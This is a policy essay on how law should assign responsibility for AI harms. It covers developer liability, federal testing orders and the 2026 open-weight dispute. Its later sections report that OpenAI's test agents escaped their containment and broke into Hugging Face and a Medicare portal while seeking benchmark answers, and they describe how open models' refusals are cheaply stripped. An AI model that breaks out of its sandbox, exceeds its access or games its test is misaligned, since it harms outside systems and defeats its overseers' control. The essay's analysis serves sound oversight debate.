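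Now suppose the likely misuser has $100,000, and the law is certain to catch this person and take all of it. Without the safeguard, the misuser can expect to pay 1% of $100,000, or $1,000. The safeguard would reduce this to $200. Even a careless user would not spend $2 million to save $800, and a criminal would not want the safeguard even for free. Only the developer can add the safeguard to a model it runs, but the developer saves nothing by adding it if the law punishes only the misuser.

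Making the developer liable for the damage can change that. The table shows what each party would expect to pay per year and whether the $2 million safeguard would be worth buying for it.

| Who pays for the harm | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving | Worth $2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuser with $100,000, always caught | $1,000 | $200 | $800 | No |
| Developer who can pay in full, always held liable | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million | Yes |
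| Developer who can pay in full, held liable one time in five | $2 million | $400,000 | $1.6 million | No |
| Developer with $100 million, always held liable | $1 million | $200,000 | $800,000 | No |

A developer that can pay damages in full will buy the safeguard if its chance of being held liable is above 25%, and one that is certain to be held liable will buy it if it has more than $250 million. The two problems also compound each other. A developer with $500 million and a 40% chance of being held liable passes both tests separately, but it would not buy the safeguard because doing so would reduce its expected liability by only $1.6 million, less than the safeguard costs.

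The threat of prison complicates the first row of the table, because a criminal with no money can still lose their freedom. That is one reason societies don't rely on fines alone to prevent crime. But prison deters only people who think they might be caught, so it does little to stop a foreign intelligence officer or a skilled criminal in a country that protects hackers.

### Where developer liability runs out

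*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses "judgment proof" for people who cannot fully pay what a court orders, and notes that firms can be judgment proof too. Even a developer with $1 billion would be if it caused $50 billion in damage. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of that damage from 1% to 0.2%. It would save society $400 million a year in expected harm. But the developer can lose no more than its $1 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected losses by only $8 million a year, and it would not buy it.

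In a later model of the same problem, Shavell (2005) found that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause take too little care and engage in the risky activity too often. He considered letting only people with enough assets take part, and requiring participants to buy insurance. Either remedy would bring back the entrenchment problem for AI. A $1 billion asset requirement would keep out more start-ups than any state disclosure law does, and insurers have little history to use in pricing a catastrophe caused by AI.

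Courts would also have trouble connecting an attack with a particular model. An intruder may use several models and leave no record of which one found the flaw. Even if investigators can identify the model, a court may blame the attacker rather than the developer. With an open-weight model, the developer may have built a good safeguard that the attacker removed. Liability would therefore give the developer a reason not to release the weights, but much less reason to improve the safeguard.

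Requiring the safeguard by law avoids these problems, but the regulator then has to know roughly how much the safeguard reduces the risk. If it actually cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to only 0.9%, it costs $2 million and prevents $1 million of expected harm. In this example, a safeguard pays for itself only if it cuts the chance by at least 0.2 percentage points, and nobody can measure the chance of a rare catastrophe that precisely.

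In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) therefore concluded that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both generally works best. The regulator sets a basic level of precaution for everyone, and the prospect of paying damages encourages companies to go further where they know more than the regulator. This is an argument against relying only on use rules, and also against rules that tell developers exactly what to do. A duty to test for dangerous abilities and guard the weights is easier to defend on these grounds than a list of required filters.

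### "AI safety is not a model property"

The strongest reply comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that whether an AI model is safe depends mostly on where and how people use it. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link, may look exactly like an ordinary work email. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model that refused to write anything useful for phishing would have to refuse to write emails.

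Finding software flaws is an even better example, because a company checking its own program and a criminal trying to break into it may ask a model exactly the same question. Blocking the question stops both. In the earlier example, if the safeguard also prevented legitimate security work worth $7 million a year, it would save $8 million in expected harm at a total cost of $9 million.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defenses should be where attacks arrive. For phishing, those defenses are email scanners and lists of dangerous links. They wanted developers and outsiders to test models mostly for early warning of what attackers would soon be able to do, and to judge each model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that from existing tools. Their earlier work with other researchers found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws.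 That finding predates Mythos Preview by about two years, so it cannot settle how much risk Mythos Preview added.

They allowed for some exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from the same year, argues for deciding risk by risk whether to intervene in the model, in the system built around it or in the place where people use it. That seems right, and the original essay doesn't really rule it out, since it says that testing and training models for safety is still useful.

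Kapoor and Narayanan applied their argument to the new models in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's unpredictable abilities justified government limits on what companies could release. They pointed out that programs called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, have for years found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download fuzzers, yet they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems than attackers do.

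They think the better response to AI is resilience, a society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Governments would pay for AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals and power companies, and reward experts for reporting flaws. For biological weapons, they would improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures help whichever model an attacker uses, whereas restrictions on models could fail as soon as someone found a cheaper way to train an equally capable one.

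The comparison with fuzzers is useful but incomplete. A fuzzer mostly detects that a program has failed, and a skilled person then has to work out whether the failure is dangerous and how to exploit it. Mythos Preview often did that work too. Defenders also benefit only if they act on what they learn. Apple can send a fix to its customers quickly, but a small hospital may run outdated software for years.

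Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this. They expect a difficult transition and say schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, and accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They mainly doubt that it can help for long, because they think open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expected in November that highly capable models would be widely available. They favored a broad set of defenses in which resilience, now the most neglected, would become central.

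Project Glasswing suggests that the two approaches depend on each other more than this debate implies. The partners found and fixed flaws, as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, and they had a head start because Anthropic kept the model from everyone else. A few months is long enough to fix many of the worst flaws in the most common programs, though it is a short time to rebuild the security of a hospital system.

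Anthropic's access program also supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The model cannot distinguish a security professional from a criminal, so Anthropic checks who is asking. That safeguard is outside the model, but the developer still has to run it. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. A legislature could therefore accept that safety is not a property of the model and still put duties on the company that sells access to it. Their argument is a better case against relying on refusals alone than for leaving developers without duties.

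They also worry about how far restrictions would go, arguing that to keep a capability away from everyone dangerous, the government would eventually have to license releases and restrict open-weight models. They treat the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk as a sign that this control had begun. The example fits poorly because, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the designation followed a dispute over military uses of Claude, not over whether a model was safe to release. But it shows that a government can use security powers against an AI company for other reasons, which is a good argument for writing narrow rules with court review.

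### The federal response

The federal government was already testing some models before release, under voluntary agreements with their developers. In August 2024 an office in the Commerce Department, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models. The Trump administration renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

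After Mythos Preview, the White House prepared an executive order on powerful models. Trump planned to sign it in May 2026 but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final version allows up to 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

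Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It directs several agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that receive the model next.

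Unlike Biden's order, Trump's order tests models for the capability itself, which avoids most of the problems with compute thresholds. But it requires nothing from developers, and it covers less than Biden's because its tests concern cyberattacks and not biological weapons. Because the tests are classified, a start-up cannot work out whether its model qualifies, and outsiders cannot check whether the government applies the same standard to every company.

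Supporters of the "regulating math" argument got much of what they wanted. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or advance approval of new models. It also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. This is almost exactly what Perault recommended, and it should help against criminals within reach of American police.

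Other parts of the order follow Kapoor and Narayanan's advice more closely. The order sets up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes. It also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The two researchers had described voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders more time if the government did it well.

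The framework's weakness is that it depends on the developer's consent. Dent reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026) that OpenAI promised to cooperate within days. A company with a valuable reputation and large government contracts has good reasons to agree. A developer with little to lose has fewer, and in Shavell's terms it is also the least likely to buy the safeguard on its own.

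An official said in August that the administration had completed the voluntary framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the text, outsiders could not tell what the companies had agreed to, or what would happen if the government found a model dangerous and its developer wanted to release it anyway.

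## The 2026 dispute over open-weight models

Anthropic could restrict Claude Mythos Preview because it kept the model's weights on its own computers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that the trusted partners used the head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. By September 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had published the weights of GLM-5.3, which could also turn software flaws into working attacks without human help.

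The "regulating math" argument's claims about competition are strongest for open-weight models, because small firms build on them. But the case for regulating only how models are used is weak here, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after publishing it. Both points became urgent in the summer of 2026.

### Washington considers restrictions

On July 16 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than its rivals, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Moonshot promised to publish the weights at the end of the month.

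US officials had been considering restrictions on Chinese models since the year before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that Americans may not supply without a license. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped these plans, but some of those officials had left by the time Kimi K3 appeared. The new talks also covered sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarizes New York Times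 reporting.

The administration's main public complaint was about distillation, training one model on another's answers. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly copying Anthropic's Fable model this way on an industrial scale. But he defended ordinary distillation and open models in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible.

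David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, attributed the push to the leading closed laboratories, writing on July 19 that they "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. Axios did not name the laboratories.

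### The letter and Anthropic's refusal

On July 24 a group of technology companies published an open letter defending open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X, so people often call it the Nvidia letter, though Fortune (2026) describes Nvidia and Microsoft as leading the coalition together. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), as the letter is titled, argues that open models let companies and universities build on advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. The signatories wanted more computing for start-ups and researchers, and opposed "premature restrictions on open models".

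They also admitted the main difficulty: "Once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control". They answered that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models, and that outsiders can find and fix problems in a model they can inspect.

The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the first list of signatories. OpenAI soon added its name, and Google followed the same weekend. By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories, including a16z and Y Combinator. OpenAI's signature was a surprise because, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), it had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models that same week. But OpenAI gave up little by signing. The letter does not oppose safety tests, so OpenAI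 could keep asking for a national framework to evaluate new models.

Anthropic did not sign, and on July 27 it published a statement by Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would be useless against attackers, since few attackers are legitimate American businesses.

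Amodei supported tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disagreed with the letter on two points, doubting that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

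Sacks's charge seems partly right. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Amodei's denial covers only bans on open models. He supports limits on chips and distillation, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But if Anthropic simply wanted those competitors banned, it would be unlikely to publish an argument that a ban on business use would achieve nothing. The letter's backers also had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, and many of the other signatories build products on models they can download for free.

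### What the government did

After the outcry, the administration backed off, at least for a while, and turned to making American models more competitive. It completed a voluntary testing framework in August, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the unpublished text explicitly rules out reading it as a restriction on open models that are already public. By mid-October the government had neither banned Chinese open-weight models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). The administration was relying on narrower measures, such as limits on what public agencies may buy.

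Adding a company to the Entity List might have achieved less than either side assumed. Z.ai was already listed when it published GLM-5.3, and Americans could still download the model for free because the list mainly controls what they send to a company, not what they get from it.

In November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees compared the models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which spread through rural American networks because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace that equipment. The committees' recommendations include building an American alternative and finding out which models companies are running.

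### Why a release cannot be undone

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can screen requests, watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts and improve its safeguards after an attack. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies that other people run, and it cannot tell who is using them or for what.

The only safeguards included in a downloaded model are those that training has built into its weights, mostly a tendency to refuse harmful requests. More training can remove them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that such refusals are often easy to reverse. Safeguards barely hindered its 2026 tests of two leading open models. The House committees put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

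Users may not need to remove an open-weight model's safeguards to get around them. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but the result fits what AISI found with earlier open models.

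Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). But the screening and monitoring apply only on services that run them, so an attacker with the weights can leave them out. Z.ai also held the weights back for two weeks while security partners evaluated the model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying an open release on safety grounds. The delay is an encouraging precedent, though two weeks gives defenders little time to repair anything.

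There is already some evidence of serious misuse. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the House committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A skilled attacker might have succeeded without it. Still, a rule on use is hard to enforce in such a case, because the attacker is hard to identify and no company could cut off access.

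### Safeguards that resist removal

A developer could instead try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed text on hazardous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights, then tried to teach the finished models the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with earlier kinds of protection, and showed no measured loss of unrelated abilities.

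This is the most promising result so far, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool. The models were also small. By the earlier formula for training compute, 300 million tokens of extra training on a model of that size would cost less than $20, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a well-funded attacker could do.

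Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. Knowledge about pathogens is in a fairly distinct body of text, and a model can be useful to most customers without it. But finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as writing the program, so filtering out what a model needs to find flaws would probably also make it worse at programming. That is unfortunate, because open models have advanced most visibly in cyberattacks.

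Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training. Researchers in this area generally try to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model, so that a developer can leave that part out of the public version. He says only that such methods may be promising. AISI thinks that several safeguards together could meaningfully reduce the risk, but that no current approach guarantees safety.

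### What open models are worth

The easiest benefit to measure is price. AISI compared open models with closed ones of similar skill on short cybersecurity tasks, counting only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Open model | Cost per task | Comparable closed model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

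GLM-5.2 cost 60% less than its counterpart, and DeepSeek's model cost about one forty-fifth as much. The second comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because its model did much worse than Opus 4.5 on a long simulated attack. The prices may not last. The House committees found that leading Chinese developers were losing a lot of money while receiving state support, and that some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

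Chinese open models are widely used, but it is hard to measure how widely. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, found more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, though many of these may be hobbyists' experiments. The House committees, which questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor coding tool, concluded that American businesses already use Chinese open models widely. There seems to be no good survey of how many start-ups build on open models. Martin Casado of a16z told The Economist in 2025 that a start-up using open models had about an 80% chance of using a Chinese one, but that was an investor's impression of the companies he met.

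Researchers need open weights for some work they can't do through a paid service. AISI uses them for some of its safety research. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Security teams also benefit from open models. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its systems in July, commercial closed models refused to analyze the attack records, so the company used open models on its own machines, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

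All this supports Howard's worry that small firms would lose the free models they build on. A ban on Chinese open models would probably have been worse for small firms than any of the state laws described earlier, because the House committees found no American open model that was competitive on both price and performance.

### The gap between open and closed models

The best open models are roughly half a year behind the best released closed models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model, released in June 2026, comparable in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI's tests put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places the newer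 GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

It is not clear whether the gap is still closing, because the estimates use different tests and cover few models. General benchmarks can also be misleading. Kimi K3 looked close to the frontier on many of them, but Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that when AISI and CAISI tested it jointly, its cyber capabilities were significantly below those of other frontier models.

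These figures count from the day a closed model comes out. Companies have often been using a model internally for some time by then, so the gap between a capability's first appearance and its open release is somewhat longer. A gap in months also doesn't measure how dangerous the trailing model is. GLM-5.3 was behind the frontier when it appeared, about five months after Mythos Preview, but by Anthropic's account it had comparable skill at building attacks. Anthropic had decided not to sell Mythos Preview to the public because of its skill at this.

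### Marginal risk

Defenders of open models usually want lawmakers to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to existing dangers. A model that gives the same help as a library book adds almost none. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a test for marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst names a specific threat, works out how serious it is without open models and how well existing defenses handle it, and then looks for evidence of what open models add. The analyst also asks how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.

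OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues report trying to make one of the models as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The modified model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and added little to what other open models could do. This is a sensible way to test an open model because it measures the version an attacker would end up with. OpenAI's comparison also shows that a developer can run such a test before release, which is roughly what a court would have wanted to see under SB 1047.

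The test's result depends heavily on which existing models a new model is compared with. GLM-5.3 added a great deal of cyber capability compared with the open models available in July. It was less capable than Mythos 5, but Anthropic let only approved organizations use Mythos 5, while GLM-5.3 was also available to everyone else. An analyst who counted every existing model as already available, whether or not criminals could use it, would wrongly conclude that GLM-5.3 added nothing.

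Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose each new open model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by a tenth. No single release looks alarming, but ten of them multiply the chance by 2.6. Each developer can truthfully say its own model added little to the ones before it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, by contrast wants policymakers to judge Chinese systems by what they can do in absolute terms, not just by how far behind they are (CNAS 2026).

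Marginal risk seems the right test for deciding whether to block a particular release, since blocking a model achieves nothing if an equally capable one is already on the internet. But it is a poor guide to how much a country should spend on defense, because that depends on the total risk.

### Rules that do not bind Chinese developers

The marginal-risk test gives opponents of American rules a strong objection. If Moonshot or Z.ai will publish a capable model anyway, a law that stops an American company from publishing a similar one prevents very little harm, and the benefits of publishing it are lost. American start-ups would then depend even more on Chinese models. The objection is much stronger than it was when Howard used Qwen 2 as an example in 2024, because the leading open models are now Chinese.

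One reply is to apply the same rules to Chinese models. Just Security's article proposes testing all models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and allowing only those that pass onto the American market. American developers would then face no special handicap at home. Such a rule could bind cloud companies, app stores and businesses, but not a criminal who downloads the weights from a server abroad. It would help mainly by giving Chinese developers that want American customers a reason to be careful.

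The same test would also be harder for open models to pass, because a closed model can rely on filters on its developer's servers, while an open one would have to be safe even after someone removed its safeguards. Above some level of capability, mandatory testing could amount to a ban on open release until researchers find safeguards that withstand attempts to remove them. Amodei reasonably wants to use tests to determine whether open models carry extra risk, but his company would find those tests easier to pass than Meta or Z.ai would.

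American rules can affect Chinese developers indirectly. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if they apply at the right points, though developers lose control of their models once they publish them. Advanced chips are the obvious point to control, and access to American models may be another. If Chinese companies rely on distillation as much as the administration alleges, requiring American developers to detect and block it would slow the development of Chinese models that no American law covers. How much they rely on it is disputed. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's.

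The other main reply is that although Chinese developers will catch up, the time before they do is valuable. Dangerous capabilities have so far appeared first in a few American companies' closed models. If those companies have to test for such capabilities, warn the government and guard the weights, defenders get several months to prepare. AISI also describes the gap as a short window for defenders. A theft of weights from one of these companies would eliminate that window, so the case for security duties does not depend on whether China adopts similar rules.

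The value of those months depends on how fast defenders can act. They were clearly useful for software, though someone still has to fix each of the 10,000 flaws and every user has to install the fix. A six-month delay would help much less against biological weapons, if Amodei is right that preparing a defense takes years. Preventing the release of a model that could help cause a pandemic would probably require Chinese cooperation. Amodei thinks limited cooperation is possible, because such a weapon would threaten China too. Beijing also has its own reasons to consider limits. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that it was apparently weighing export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models.

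## The Hugging Face intrusion during an internal OpenAI test

A developer can lose control of a model even without publishing its weights. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models, including one it had never released, escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

According to the "regulating math" argument, harm occurs when a customer uses a model. The intrusion happened during an internal test, with no customer and no release, so it tests both that claim and the claim that existing law covers the harm.

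### From the first warnings to disclosure

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI's models were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in attacking software. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products because the company wanted to measure what they could do. The set included 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these looked for help outside the test. They broke into Hugging Face for data that might raise their scores. The break-in did not help them, and most already had the answers they needed but kept going because they misunderstood how OpenAI graded the test.

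The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026). They also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and read 956 stored secrets belonging to OpenAI. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

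| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June | An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, and the staff on duty let the test continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal service fails, and later resumes testing |
| July 10–12 | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its servers |
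| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose model was behind it |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI notices unusual activity, connects it to Hugging Face, and tells the company and the public |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report |
| Late September | The Australian government reveals the Medicare breach |

OpenAI conceded in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". That understates the problem, because the company had seen agents reach the internet without permission about six weeks before the attack. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant the agents' earlier behavior was. This sounds like an ordinary communication failure in a large company, the kind of failure that safety rules in other industries mostly exist to catch.

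OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in just a day after making the connection. But according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May, and OpenAI had not disclosed either incident.

The Medicare breach took even longer to come out. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent working on a health research task got into a portal for statistics from Australia's public health insurance system. The agent opened public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The government learned of this only in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according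 to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

OpenAI was not unusually careless by its industry's standards. Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed that their models hacked other organizations (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

### Harm without a customer

MacCarthy and Beier (2026) argue in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the intrusion resulted from testing procedures that were inadequate to prevent foreseeable harm before any outsider had access to the model, rather than from a product that lacked safeguards. They want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026),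 writing that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organization Apollo Research, had already pointed out that companies would use the most advanced systems internally first, and called this a key source of both benefits and risks.

MacCarthy and Beier write that the models involved were unreleased, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, seems to have been on the market already. This makes little difference, because the agents that broke in were running inside OpenAI with reduced safeguards and were not serving anyone else.

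They also argue that because no containment is perfect, companies should slow the growth of capabilities until better controls exist. The July incident supports this argument less well, since by their own account better controls were available and might have worked. It is good evidence for a duty to use such controls, but only suggestive evidence about what would happen to a company that used all of them.

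This incident contradicts the simple form of the claim about the point of use. Howard wrote in 2023 that developing a model could not be a harmful activity, but here a developer's own test led to a break-in at another company. The agents took credentials and private code from a company whose servers thousands of other developers rely on. A skeptic could call the harm small because nobody was hurt, but it was mostly luck that the agents were looking only for exam answers.

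### Computer-crime law and intent

The policy version of the argument would be much stronger if existing law dealt adequately with the break-in. The best fit seems to be the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would make them read like an indictment with a confession attached. Johnson (2026) quotes the remark in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* and explains why an indictment is unlikely.

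The act punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorization. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and nobody in charge seems to have known about the attack while it was happening. One part of the act covers people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they broke in intentionally. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson, "I would not be looking at a CFAA charge". Kiran Raj, another former official, thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company that built it.

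Some lawyers disagree. The privacy lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company this happened to could say it had no idea, so their argument gets stronger with each incident. Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge by showing willful blindness, which Just Security describes as deliberately avoiding the facts that would make one's conduct unlawful. They would most naturally point to OpenAI's warnings in May and June. But staff who see an alert and misjudge it have been careless rather than willfully blind, and carelessness is not enough under this law.

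The government has shown little interest in interpreting the statute more broadly. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", which leaves out OpenAI. Attorney General Todd Blanche promised only to investigate anyone in AI who violates criminal law. Trump's June order to prosecutors is also written for cases in which a person planned the crime.

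Britain has a similar gap. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, Mishcon de Reya notes that the country's computer-misuse law dates from 1990, and asks whether it should be an offense to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do real damage. In the United States, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

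### Negligence and the first lawsuit

Negligence law does not require intent. A victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a loss. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting anyone to be bitten but knowing that tigers are dangerous.

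There is decent evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen trouble. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a blog post, cites the paper that introduced ExploitGym in May, whose sixteen authors included OpenAI staff. In the paper's tests, an earlier model, GPT-5.5, captured 210 answers, but 90 did not count because the model had used a different flaw from the assigned one. This shows that agents would not stick to the intended problem, but it does not show that they would attack another company. The internal warnings are better evidence because they concerned agents getting out.

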